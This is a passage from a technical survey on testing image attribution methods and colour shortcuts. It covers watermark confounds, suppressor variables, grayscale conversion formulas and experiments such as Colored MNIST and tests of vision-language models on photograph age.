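The table shows averages for cat images with the watermark. A value of 1 means the area gets as much attribution per pixel as the rest of the image. The watermark covers 12% of the image, so a value of 2 corresponds to a mask share of 0.24. LRP appears in two versions, ε and αβ, which differ in how they divide the score among a layer's inputs. Deconvolution passes only positive signals back through the network.

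| Method | Trained on confounded set | Trained on balanced set | Trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Laplace filter (no network) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Without the watermark, the same area of the cat images had values between 0.99 and 1.24 for the five attribution methods.

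Across all the networks, the presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or uninformative in training accounted for only 2% to 3%. A user who saw the watermark highlighted could not have told which of the two it had been. Clark and colleagues conclude that salience, meaning brightness and sharp local contrast in the test image, best predicts high attribution, and that what the network learned matters much less.

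The high values for networks trained without watermarks may not all be mistakes. Those networks' AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half of the images in each class had a watermark, so the unfamiliar watermark affected their predictions.

In a test that provides stronger evidence, the researchers reversed the coding of the images, so that 0 meant the brightest value and 1 the darkest. They then trained new networks, which performed about as well as the earlier ones. The pictures were the same, but gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients did so for two of the three training sets. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance.

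At least for integrated gradients, the reversal probably occurs because the method multiplies by the difference between the image and an all-zero baseline. This baseline is black in one coding and white in the other, so the method compares the image with a different reference in each. Deconvolution does not multiply by the pixel values, and its result did not reverse.

The second experiment in *Feature salience* used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole images. The researchers stored each image as hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue, and reshaped the distribution of its lightness. In the confounded set, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced set, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the baseline set, all images had the same lightness distribution.

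They then divided the attribution to the lightness channel by the average attribution to the three channels. With every method except deconvolution, this ratio was higher for bright test images than for dark ones, whichever set the network had trained on. Yet the networks differed greatly, and the AUROC of those trained on the confounded set fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. Only deconvolution's attributions depended mainly on the training set, with lightness receiving more attribution in both dark and bright images when it had been a shortcut in training.

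Four of the five methods in the study depended on brightness in at least one experiment. This exposes a weakness in tests with white digits on darker backgrounds, where a method that favours bright pixels gets a good mask share. An experimenter can check for this by repeating the test with the coding reversed. The inverted strokes of MNIST-M also remove much of the advantage. The study used one basic network design and default settings for all five methods, so it doesn't show that attribution methods in general ignore the model.

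### What a correct explanation should mark

Even if a method ignored salience, researchers would still disagree about whether suppressors should count as important. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes two meanings of importance, influence on the model's decision and a statistical relation to the label, and argues that a feature should count as important only if it has the latter. Stefan Haufe, a co-author of *XAI-TRIS* and *Feature salience*, has defended this requirement in a series of papers with colleagues.

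They base their argument on how people use explanations. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, describe a model that predicts epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a sensor over an unaffected region to cancel noise. A heatmap that marks both regions could persuade a doctor that both are involved in the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) says that people also use explanations to decide what to change. Changing a suppressor can alter the model's output but does not affect the outcome the model is meant to predict.

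On the opposing view, an explanation should report whatever the model computes with, which is what DFKI means by fidelity. A heatmap that leaves out x2 would then be wrong, because a one-unit change in x2 moves the classifier's output as much as a one-unit change in x1. Leaving out x2 can also be dangerous if someone uses the classifier on new images in which x2 shows an unrelated piece of background with the same standard deviation. The classifier then has two sources of noise instead of none, and its accuracy falls from 100% to about 59%, which is worse than using x1 alone. A user whose heatmap marked only x1 would have had no warning of this. *Feature salience* accepts that changes in suppressors can harm a model's performance on new data.

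The same two heatmaps therefore get opposite verdicts:

| Heatmap of x1 − x2 | Mask share | Marks only pixels related to the label | Reports what the classifier uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels equally | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| Only x1 | 1.0 | Yes | No |

The Pattern method, which produces the second heatmap, scores each pixel by its covariance with the model's output. For the classifier x1 − x2, the output is y, so the scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. But for a classifier that uses only x1, the scores are 10 and 9, because the two pixels share most of their variation. The method then marks x2, a background pixel that is unrelated to the label and that the classifier ignores, which is wrong by either standard. It reliably leaves a suppressor unmarked only if the model has learned to cancel the noise.

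Gjølbye and colleagues extend the idea to non-linear models with PatternLocal, which approximates the model near one image by a linear one and then applies a similar correction using nearby training images. They report fewer false positives than with other methods on *XAI-TRIS*, but they tuned the settings on a validation set using masks that a user of ordinary photographs would not have. The correction uses the model's output instead of the true label, since using the label "would explain the task, not the model", so even supporters of the statistical requirement want a heatmap to depend on the model.

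Their requirement also needs a qualification for non-linear tasks. In the XOR task, each shape is added in half the images of both classes and subtracted in the other half. No single pixel is related to the label on its own, although the shapes together determine it completely. *XAI-TRIS* therefore also accepts features associated with the label "by construction". But an XOR pixel statistically resembles a suppressor, because both are uninformative alone and useful in combination with another pixel. A researcher can tell them apart only by knowing how the images were produced, which is possible for tetrominoes but rarely for photographs.

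The statistical requirement suits readers who want to learn about the disease or the digits, while fidelity suits those who want to know how the model might fail. Fidelity is the more appropriate standard for testing whether an interpretability method shows what a classifier uses.

### Choosing a mask

If an explanation should mark only label-related pixels, a mask-based score can count attribution to suppressors as an error, regardless of whether the network uses them. But a mask that covers only one digit's strokes may still be too small. The empty space at the left of a 3 helps distinguish it from an 8, so those background pixels are related to the label across the dataset. In the linear and multiplicative tasks of *XAI-TRIS*, a missing T is as informative as a visible L, so every mask includes both shape positions.

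If an explanation should report what the model uses, a low mask share on a smooth or photographic background could mean either that the method failed or that the network is using the background to cancel noise. Independent noise rules out cancellation, but a low share could still reflect informative gaps. A method that scores well on independent noise and poorly on correlated noise may therefore be describing both networks correctly.

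One dataset in *EXACT* allows a more precise test. Each 8 by 8 image contains two blobs on the left whose brightness depends on the label, and two blobs at the top whose brightness varies independently of it. The two patterns overlap in the top left corner, so a model can use the top right blob to cancel the unwanted variation there. The rest of the image contains only noise, so an experimenter can measure attribution to the top right blob and to the noise separately. If the model uses the top right blob, marking it is an error only by the statistical standard, while marking the noise is an error by both standards.

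## What grayscale conversion removes and what it leaves

Many of the datasets described so far are in colour, and a network may use the colour as a shortcut or to find the digit. A grayscale control repeats an experiment on images without colour to see which results depended on colour. But conversion to gray can turn a colour cue into a brightness cue or make a digit disappear.

### The common conversions

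A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, for red, green and blue (R, G and B), usually from 0 to 255. A grayscale image stores one. Most software calculates it as a weighted sum called luma, in which green counts most because people see green light as brighter than red or blue:

luma = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

The *Color conversions* manual page for OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, gives this formula. Experimenters also use the channel average, (R + G + B)/3, or the sum, which differs from the average only in scale. Others keep a single channel or take the largest of the three values.

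Luma only approximates luminance, the physical measure of how bright light appears to a standard observer. Stored pixel values are not proportional to light, because the sRGB standard, which most digital images follow, applies a curve that gives dark tones more of the available values. Yohanandan, Dyer and colleagues (2017), in *Saliency Preservation in Low-Resolution Grayscale Images*, undo this curve first. For each channel value C, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

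linear C = C / 12.92 if C is at most 0.04045

linear C = ((C + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4 otherwise

luminance = 0.2126 × linear R + 0.7152 × linear G + 0.0722 × linear B

Applying the sRGB curve to the result turns it back into an ordinary pixel value. The table shows how five conversions change three pure colours and a red digit (255, 0, 0) on a green background (0, 130, 0).

| Conversion | Full red | Full green | Full blue | Red digit on green background |
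|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luma | 76 | 150 | 29 | 76 on 76 |
| Channel average | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 on 43 |
| Largest channel | 255 | 255 | 255 | 255 on 130 |
| Green channel only | 0 | 255 | 0 | 0 on 130 |
| Luminance, with the curve reapplied | 127 | 220 | 76 | 127 on 111 |

In *Why You Should Forget Luminance Conversion and Do Something Better*, Nguyen and Brown compared several conversions with true luminance from a camera that records the full spectrum. On a colour chart, the luma weights gave an average error of 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the researchers first undid the gamma curve, and 0.252 when they didn't. Matlab and OpenCV skip that step. Even with it, luminance from an ordinary photograph is approximate, because cameras apply their own curves. Nguyen and Brown argue that most computer-vision tasks don't need true luminance. A grayscale control doesn't need it either, but the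 experimenter needs to know which colours become the same gray.

### When a colour code becomes a brightness code

Suppose all the 0s in a dataset are red, all the 1s green and all the 2s blue, on a black background. Luma conversion gives solid strokes values of 76, 150 and 29, so a network can still identify the class from brightness alone. Averaging the channels gives all three a value of 85, which removes this cue. An experimenter who used luma might find that accuracy stayed high and wrongly conclude that the network had never relied on the colours.

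The channel average works here only because the three colours' channel values have the same sum. Yellow (255, 255, 0) becomes 170, twice as bright as red. Colours in a larger palette are unlikely to have equal sums unless they are chosen that way. *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020), for example, spreads its ten class colours as widely as possible over the RGB range, which makes them easier to distinguish in colour but does not equalize their brightness.

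Even similar colours can remain distinct in grayscale. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) coloured the 1s in their training set around teal (0, 128, 128) and the 3s around a slightly brighter blue (0, 149, 182). Those average colours become grey levels of 90 and 108 when converted by luma, or 85 and 110 when the channels are averaged. They also varied the colour from image to image, which makes brightness a less reliable cue to the digit but doesn't remove the cue.

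The same paper has direct evidence of such a leak, from photographs of cats and dogs. One training set had bright dogs and dark cats, and the other had dark dogs and bright cats. The table shows accuracy for networks trained on one set and tested on the other. The last row shows the paper's own method, which penalizes a network for keeping colour information in its internal features.

| | Trained on bright dogs and dark cats | Trained on dark dogs and bright cats |
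|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 75.0% | 66.5% |
| Grayscale images | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Colour images, with the penalty | 90.3% | 87.3% |

Converting the images to grayscale reduced the bias, but a large part of it remained. The researchers attribute this to having sorted the animals by brightness, which conversion preserves. Loss of useful colour information probably explains little of the remaining error. On a more varied test set, the first grayscale network agreed with a network trained on all 25,000 labeled images 94.8% of the time, compared with 92.5% for its colour counterpart.

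### When the digit disappears

The red digit on the green background shows the opposite failure, since it is easy to read in colour but invisible in gray. The digit's luma is 0.299 × 255 and the background's is 0.587 × 130, both about 76. The outline disappears too, because each edge pixel is a mixture of the two colours, and any mixture of two colours with the same luma also has that luma, apart from rounding.

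Accuracy may fall after such a conversion because the digits are no longer legible, even if the network never used colour as a shortcut. Scoring heatmaps against the mask also becomes pointless. If only one class had these colours, a network could learn that a blank image means that class.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable because 256 levels per channel give about 16.8 million colours but only 256 grays, so an average of 65,536 colours share each gray. The channel average fails on other pairs, including a full red digit on a full green background. Both colours become 85, so the digit disappears for the same reason the colour code did.

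Kanan and Cottrell (2012), in *Color-to-Grayscale*, compare grayscale conversions on an Ishihara plate, a test for colour blindness in which coloured dots form a number. Using luminance or the channel average removed most of the contrast between the number 29 and the dots around it, while taking the largest channel preserved it. They saw the same pattern with red berries on a green shrub. The choice of conversion also affected recognition accuracy on every dataset of faces, textures and objects they tested, and they ask researchers to report which conversion they used.

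Randomly chosen colours can still give the digit and background nearly the same gray. If an experimenter draws the two colours independently, with all RGB values equally likely, about 11% of the pairs differ by less than 10 levels of luma. Comparing the gray values inside and around the digit's mask before training will identify these images. Choosing colour pairs with enough luma contrast in advance is safer, because discarding images afterwards could link backgrounds to labels.

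Some conversions adapt to each image to keep colour contrasts visible. *Perceptually Consistent Color-to-Gray Image Conversion* (You, Barnes and Walker, 2016) presents one that turns sharp changes in colour into sharp changes in brightness. Its example is Monet's *Impression, Sunrise*, where an ordinary conversion can make the sunrise look like fog. This kind of conversion helps people read charts in black and white, but it makes a poor grayscale control because it is designed to carry colour information into the gray image.

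### What survives

Conversions such as luma and the channel average treat each pixel separately, so they preserve any pattern that doesn't depend on colour alone. Several of the shortcuts described earlier survive:

- Background texture survives wherever it includes differences in brightness. A network that has memorized which CIFAR-10 pictures belong to which digit can probably learn to recognize the gray versions too.
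- Position survives, so a white square that appears in a different place for each class is as informative as before.
- Stroke thickness survives as long as the strokes are visible. It includes the total number of lit pixels, which can separate some digits without any information about shape.
- Intensity cues survive. The gray square in Decoy MNIST doesn't change at all, because its red, green and blue values are equal and the luma weights add up to 1.

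A grayscale control removes at most the shortcuts that depended on colour, and only if the conversion hasn't turned them into brightness cues. It therefore can't show that a model is free of shortcuts in general.

### Repairing a brightness leak

The most direct repair is to choose colours with matched brightness. Red (255, 0, 0), green (0, 130, 0) and a light blue (53, 53, 255) all have a luma of 76. Pure blue can't reach that value, so the blue includes some red and green. These colours match only under the luma conversion, and averaging their channels instead gives 85, 43 and 120. Matching brightness also reduces contrast, since strokes on black have a brightness of 76 instead of up to 255. If the background is coloured too, its luma must differ from the digit's, or the digit will disappear.

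Histogram equalisation replaces each gray value with one based on its rank among the image's pixels. Making all the strokes on a black background half as bright doesn't change the brightness order of the pixels, so the equalised image is nearly the same. Kanan and Cottrell's results give some indirect support for relying on order. Of the four image descriptors they tested, the one that uses only whether pixels are brighter or darker than their neighbours was the least affected by the choice of grayscale conversion on three of four datasets.

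Equalisation doesn't remove all traces of colour when colour changes the brightness order of pixels. On a uniform gray background of 100, a red digit with a luma of 76 is darker than its surroundings and a green one with a luma of 150 is brighter, and equalisation preserves this order. Rounding can also leave traces of colour. After conversion to luma, a pure blue digit on black has at most 30 different gray values and a pure green one has up to 151, a difference that equalisation can't undo. On smooth backgrounds, equalisation may amplify faint noise, which changes the difficulty of the task.

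Randomised brightness multiplies each gray image by a random factor, chosen independently of the class. This makes brightness a less reliable code for colour, but a moderate range of factors removes little of the colour information. With factors between 0.5 and 1.5, a blue stroke ends up between 15 and 44, a red one between 38 and 114, and a green one between 75 and 225. If the three colours are equally common and all factors equally likely, someone who saw only the stroke's brightness could still name the colour correctly about 89% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. A wider range would remove more of the information, but it would also make more digits too faint to read or push bright strokes past the maximum value.

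For synthetic digits, the dataset's maker can set each stroke's gray value independently of its original colour. This completely removes the colour code from the strokes, provided that the background's brightness is also unrelated to that colour. The result is no longer a plain grayscale conversion of the colour image. The method also requires a mask of the strokes, so it doesn't work for ordinary photographs.

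After any of these repairs, the experimenter can check for a leak by training a small classifier to predict the original colour from the gray image. *Learning Not to Learn* uses a related network, with two convolutional layers, to predict colour from another network's features. The check needs images with randomly assigned colours, because if every 3 is red, a classifier can predict red by recognising the digit, even if no colour information remains. With ten equally common, randomly assigned colours, accuracy should be about 10% if no colour leaks, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points on 10,000 test images.

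A score near 10% shows only that this classifier found no leak. Testing the same design on unrepaired luma images, where a leak exists, would show whether it can find one. As with a probe, a higher score doesn't show that the network under study uses the information.

### Gray images in a network built for colour

A network trained on colour images takes three numbers per pixel as input. The usual solution is to copy the gray value into all three channels. OpenCV does this when it converts gray to RGB, and PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, offers it as an option.

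Copying the gray value into all three channels gives the image the right format, but the image may still be unlike those the network was trained on. At each pixel, a filter in the first layer adds up w_R × R + w_G × G + w_B × B, where the w's are its weights. With three equal channels, this becomes (w_R + w_G + w_B) × gray. A filter with weights of 1, −1 and 0, which subtracts green from red, now gives 0 everywhere. Later layers that learned to use such filters therefore receive a pattern that occurred rarely or never in training.

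Unfamiliar patterns across the colour channels can be enough to make a network misclassify digits. In *On the Ability of CNNs to Extract Color-Invariant Intensity-Based Features*, Elavarthi, Lee and Ralescu (2023) trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits that appeared only in the green channel. It classified 99% of new green digits correctly, but only 40% when each digit was randomly red, green or blue. Green digits made up about a third of that test and account for 33 of the 40 points, so the network must have been right on only about 10% of the red and blue ones, no better than guessing. When each image had a red, a green and a blue band, accuracy was 21%. A network trained on single-channel digits in all three colours scored 97% to 99% on all three tests.

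A green-only training set is an extreme case, and none of these tests used three equal channels. The change is probably much smaller for a large network trained on varied images. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) compared colour images with their gray versions in CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. The average cosine similarity between their internal representations was about 0.9 (the maximum is 1). This suggests most of the representation survives, though the figure is hard to judge without knowing how similar two unrelated images are.

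Unfamiliar input also complicates tests on plain MNIST. In *REPAIR* (2019), a network trained on digits whose colours were strongly linked to their labels did badly on the original gray digits. *REPAIR* reasonably concludes that the network had mostly learned colour, but some of the errors may have occurred because it had not been trained on white strokes. Training a new network on gray images avoids this problem, but it shows only whether a network can learn the task without colour, not how much the original network relied on colour.

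## Experiments that take colour away

Researchers have taken colour out of image experiments in four main ways, which answer different questions:

- Training and testing in gray shows how well a network can do the task without colour. It shows nothing about a network trained in colour.
- Training in colour and testing in gray examines the colour network itself. But its accuracy can fall because it relied on colour, because gray images are unfamiliar to it, or because the conversion hid the object.
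- Training in colour and testing with wrong colours means giving each class another class's colours, or swapping the colour channels. If the network then names the class that had those colours in training, it is following colour. Reassigning backgrounds works on the same principle.
- Probing a network's internal activity on gray images shows whether information about colour is still present, but not whether the network uses it.

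### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, created Colored MNIST to test a training method. They test networks on a reversed colour code and include a network trained in gray for comparison. There are only two classes, and a program makes each image in three steps:

1. It gives the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. It flips each label with a probability of 25%.
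3. It colours the digit red if the label is now 1 and green if it is 0, but swaps the colour with a probability of 20% in one training set, 10% in a second training set and 90% in the test set.

The digit's shape therefore predicts the label 75% of the time in all three sets. Colour predicts it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training sets, but only 10% of the time in the test set. If the two training sets are equally large, a rule that uses only colour, predicting 1 for red and 0 for green, is right on (80 + 90)/2 = 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images.

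Using shape as well as colour doesn't make this rule more accurate in training. Over both training sets, colour is right 85% of the time and shape 75%, so when the two disagree, colour is more likely to be right. Some labels are flipped to ensure this. Without the flips, shape would predict the label perfectly, and a network might have learned to use the digit, as Hidayat's did when each class had many backgrounds.

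The table compares these two rules with the networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained. The networks' results are averages over ten runs.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-only rule (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape-only rule (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary network | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network trained with the invariance method | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary network, trained and tested in gray | 73.5% | 73.0% |

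The ordinary network mostly classified the digits by colour. Unfamiliar input can't explain its test score of 17.1%, because the test digits are red and green like the training digits, and a network making random predictions would score about 50%.

The model did not always follow colour. If it read the digits correctly, it would have to go against colour in about 11% of the test images where colour and shape disagree to reach its test accuracy of 17.1%. Its training accuracy is above 85%, the most any general rule could achieve, so it must also have memorized some training images.

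The gray network came within about two points of the 75% limit, so the digits are legible and a network of this kind can learn the task from shape. The ordinary network therefore failed even though the images contained usable shape information. An ordinary test would have hidden the gray network's advantage, because on new images with the training sets' colour code, a network that follows colour would score about 85% and the gray network about 73%.

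Each image has only a red and a green channel, one containing the digit and the other zero. The published code converts the image to gray by adding the two channels, which restores the original gray digit regardless of its colour. A luma conversion weights green more than red, so brightness would still have indicated the label, and the network trained on gray images could have failed the test too. Its nearly equal training and test accuracies are good evidence that no such cue remained.

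### A network that sees only colour

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) added the opposite control in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* Their colour-only network receives only two numbers, which indicate whether the digit is red or green. They compared it with a digit-only network that receives a 14 by 14 gray image.

The results appear only in plots, but the colour-only classifier's accuracy can be worked out because, with two possible inputs, it can follow just four rules. It can answer 1 for red and 0 for green, do the reverse, or always give one of the two answers. Training favours the first rule, which is 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate in testing. The colour-only and digit-only networks show the accuracy that results from relying completely on each cue, and the ordinary network's test accuracy of 17.1% is much closer to the colour-only result.

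Kamath and colleagues also reduce the task to two inputs, x1 for shape and x2 for colour, each either +1 or −1. The model with the lowest squared error on the training data is then approximately

output = 0.29 × x1 + 0.60 × x2

and the sign of the output is the answer. The sign always matches x2. Shape only affects the size of the output, which is 0.89 when the two cues agree and 0.31 when they don't.

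A network trained in colour can do well on gray images and still follow colour whenever it is available. Suppose that, in this simple model, a gray image sets x2 to 0. The output becomes 0.29 × x1, and the model is right 75% of the time, the best possible result from shape alone. The gray test would give an experimenter no sign that colour had decided every answer in the colour images. A real network may not treat gray as halfway between red and green, as the model does here.

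### Training a network to ignore colour

The invariance method keeps the colour images and tries to make the network ignore cues whose reliability varies between training sets. It minimizes the sum, over the two sets, of

error + λ × (slope of the error with respect to w, at w = 1)²

where w is a number that multiplies the network's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero if making the network more or less confident would not reduce its error. An output based on colour should be more confident in the set where colour is right 90% of the time than in the one where it is right 80% of the time, so no single scale suits both. An output based on shape can suit both, because shape is equally reliable in each.

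The method raised test accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9%, but the second figure is probably too high. According to Kamath and colleagues, the method's settings in the original experiment were chosen partly by their accuracy on the test set, which gave the method a considerable advantage over ordinary training. When they used squared error and chose the settings from the training sets alone, the selected network had a notably higher test error than a model that always outputs zero.

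The invariance method can increase reliance on colour. In one variant of the two-input task, shape predicts the label 90% of the time, and colour predicts it 80% of the time in one training set and 75% in the other. When colour is reversed in the test, a model that uses only shape has an error of 0.18, the ordinary model has 0.28, and the model that best satisfies the penalty has 0.38. In experiments with real networks on coloured digits, the invariance method and ordinary training did about equally badly. Training in gray is more reliable because a network can't use colour it never receives, as long as the conversion to gray removes all the colour information.

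### A colour cue that nobody planted

Colour can be a shortcut even when it has no obvious connection with the task. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network to predict the relative position of two patches from the same unlabelled photograph. They hoped that it would learn to recognize objects, since someone who knows what a cat looks like can tell that an ear belongs above a nose.

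The network also learned an easier method, which was to locate patches using colour distortion from the camera lens. A lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, which leaves thin coloured fringes along edges. The green channel is often shifted slightly towards the centre of the picture relative to red and blue. This shift varies across the picture, so the network can estimate where each patch came from without recognizing anything in it.

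The researchers tried two remedies. One shifted green and magenta towards gray, which suppressed the colour difference that the fringes produce. The other replaced two of the three colour channels in each patch, chosen at random, with noise, so the network could not compare channels.

Luma conversion might not remove this cue completely. Suppose the green channel is shifted by one pixel at an edge between black and white. The affected pixel has a luma of 150 if it is lit only in green and 105 if it is lit only in red and blue. The gray image therefore retains a faint trace of the direction of the shift, although normal edge blur would make it harder to detect. Keeping a single channel avoids the problem because there is no other channel to compare it with.

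### Photographs in gray and in the wrong colours

Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, trained convolutional networks on ordinary colour photographs and tested the networks on new photographs in three versions. The first was unchanged. The second was converted to gray with luma weights and copied into three channels. The third had its colour channels rotated, which could turn a red strawberry blue.

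The table shows results for ResNet-18, an older convolutional network, on three datasets: 200 species of bird, 102 kinds of flower and 37 breeds of cat and dog. The researchers trained one set of networks from scratch. They trained a second set from networks already trained on ImageNet, first with random colour changes and random channel orders, and then with normal colours only.

| Dataset and training | Normal colours | Gray | Wrong colours |
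|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, from scratch | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Birds, with channel switching | 71.5% | 45.4% | 69.9% |
| Flowers, from scratch | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| Flowers, with channel switching | 97.2% | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| Pets, from scratch | 68.6% | 47.8% | 31.8% |
| Pets, with channel switching | 87.2% | 77.7% | 85.8% |

All the networks trained from scratch did best on images in normal colours and worst on images in the wrong colours. Singh and colleagues conclude that networks often depend heavily on colour, and that how much they do varies more with the dataset than with the type of network.

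It is harder to determine how much of the fall in accuracy on gray pictures was due to reliance on colour. A network of the same design classified 85.4% of the gray flowers correctly after channel switching, so most of the gray flower pictures contain enough information to classify them, and lost information can't be the main reason for the fall. The network trained from scratch had not learned to use that information. Prior training on ImageNet accounts for much of the difference, since it raised accuracy on gray flowers to 64.8% even without colour changes.

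The bird results show how hard it is to tell from the gray test whether a network uses colour. After training with switched channels, the network did almost as well in the wrong colours as in normal ones, but it still lost 26 points in gray. It may have used colour contrasts that survive a change of channel order, such as the boundary between a bird's red breast and brown wing. The drop could also reflect unfamiliarity, since the network had probably trained on few fully gray images. The conversion may also have merged colours that separate one species from another.

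Singh and colleagues trained only on colour images. Training and testing a network on gray photographs of the birds would have helped to separate these explanations. If that network had scored about 70%, the gray photographs would contain enough information for the task, and merged colours could not explain the fall to 45.4%.

### Gray images still suggest colours

A network may associate an object in a gray picture with a colour because it recognizes the object. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, studied this with 708 kinds of object that have a typical colour, such as bananas. They converted up to five pictures of each kind to gray and equalised their histograms to reduce brightness cues. They then trained linear probes on the internal activity of five image networks to predict which of ten colours was typical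 of the object.

The probes were right for 40.2% to 43.8% of the objects, depending on the network. Always naming the most common colour, white, would be right for 14%. The researchers tested each probe on kinds of object it had not been trained on, so it could not have memorized that bananas are yellow. It had to rely on something that bananas share with other yellow things. With colour images, accuracy was 33 to 40 percentage points higher.

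The researchers used pairs of normal and recoloured pictures, such as a red strawberry and a blue one, to check that the original colour had not leaked through the conversion. After conversion to gray, probes for the colour the recoloured picture had shown did about as well as always naming the most common colour. Probes for the object's typical colour did well on both versions, so red could still be predicted from a gray strawberry that had been blue.

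Brightness may still contribute a little. For one network, DINOv2, accuracy fell from 48.6% on plain gray images to 43.8% after equalisation. Nearly a third of the objects are typically black, white or gray, and equalisation doesn't hide whether an object is darker than its surroundings. But the probes' predictions also depended on what the object seemed to be. In later layers of four of the networks, about 55% to 65% of the colour probe's predictions matched the typical colour of whatever object a second probe had identified.

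If all the 3s in a training set are red, a probe could predict the original colour of a gray 3 from its shape, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that colour leaked through the grayscale conversion.

A probe can also miss information that a network still holds. Chen and colleagues compared CLIP with a version trained further as part of mPLUG-Owl, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. Probes identified the object in 64.4% of gray pictures using the original CLIP's activity, but in only 7.0% using the retrained version's. Much of the information was easy to read again in the output of the model's next component, before it reached the part that produces language. The retrained CLIP had probably stored it in a form that a linear probe could not read.

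Learned associations may also affect a model's answers. The researchers showed three vision-language models the gray pictures and asked what colour the object in each image was. The models answered "gray" for only 14.9% to 23.4% of the objects.

### How far a representation moves

The size of the change that grayscale conversion makes in a network's internal representation doesn't show whether the change matters. In CLIP, the average cosine similarity of about 0.9 between a colour image and its gray version may look like a small change. For representations scaled to a length of 1, the distance between two of them is

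√(2 × (1 − similarity))

so a similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of about 0.45. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* gives some idea of what such a distance can mean. In CLIP, paintings by people and by AI systems fall into largely separate groups along the two directions in which the paintings vary most. By changing each pixel value by less than 5% of its range, which is almost invisible, the researcher moved four AI-generated paintings by 0.21 to 0.47 in these two directions.

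Grayscale conversion therefore moves an image about as far as the largest of these shifts. The two groups of paintings still remain separate in gray, so most of the movement is probably in directions other than the one that separates them. This is good evidence that the separation doesn't depend mainly on colour. For a grayscale control, checking whether the result still holds is more useful than measuring how far the images move.

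### Gray photographs look old

Gray can itself be a cue. Most old photographs are black and white, so a model trained on many pictures can learn to associate gray with age. Zhou, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Time*, showed ten vision-language models 1,200 pairs of colour photographs and asked which photograph in each pair was older. They then repeated the test with only the older photograph converted to gray, and again with only the newer one converted. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

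| Model | Both in colour | Older one gray | Newer one gray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 86.3% | 88.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | 86.3% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.8% | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.4% | 87.0% | 56.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9% | 90.6% | 24.9% |
| Average of all ten | 70.9% | 84.5% | 47.3% |

Accuracy rose by nearly 14 points when gray pointed to the right answer and fell by nearly 24 when it pointed to the wrong one. If gray images were merely unfamiliar, or had lost useful detail, accuracy should have fallen in both tests. InternVL3.5-8B usually chose the gray photograph regardless of which was older. Qwen3-VL-235B was no less affected than Qwen3-VL-8B, although it has about thirty times as many parameters.

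The study has no test in which both photographs are gray. Such a test would show how well the models can date photographs without colour, because gray would no longer favour either picture. The existing tests measure the association between gray and age, not how much the models need colour to date a photograph.

Zhou and colleagues also prompted five of the models to consider whether their answer would change if the two photographs swapped colours. The accuracy gap between the two gray tests shrank from 48.5 to 27.5 points, because accuracy rose from about 39% to 49% when the newer photograph was gray and fell from about 87% to 76% when the older one was. On average over the two tests, the models were no better at identifying the older photograph.

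## Checking whether apparent interpretability survives both controls

When an interpretability method produces clean heatmaps or readable weights, the result may be partly due to the images. A digit is easy to find if its colour appears nowhere else in the image, and a grayscale control removes that cue. An empty background contains nothing irrelevant for a method to mark, which an added background changes. The design below combines both controls and is a suggestion, not an established procedure.

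### A two-by-two design

An experimenter makes four versions of the same digit images, in colour or gray and with random or label-linked backgrounds. Both kinds of background use the same pictures and differ only in how these are paired with the digits. Each class should have only a few background pictures of its own, since Hidayat's networks made little use of the link between background and label when there were many.

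The experimenter trains new networks on each version, because a network trained on colour images may fail on gray ones just for lack of training on them. The digits also have to stay visible in gray. Nouwens's network performed best with magenta digits, but magenta has a luma of 105 and would fade into many gray photographs. Yellow (255, 255, 0) has a luma of 226, so only very bright areas would hide it. The experimenter can leave out pictures with large, very bright areas, but must do this before assigning pictures to classes.

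Three measurements are useful for each version:

- Accuracy on new digits, once with the same pairing as in training and once with every background reassigned to another class. The second figure shows how far the network depends on the link.
- The mask share of the heatmaps, on digits with the same pairing as in training.
- A readability score, such as how often people who see only the heatmap can name the digit. A classifier trained on plain digits could replace the readers.

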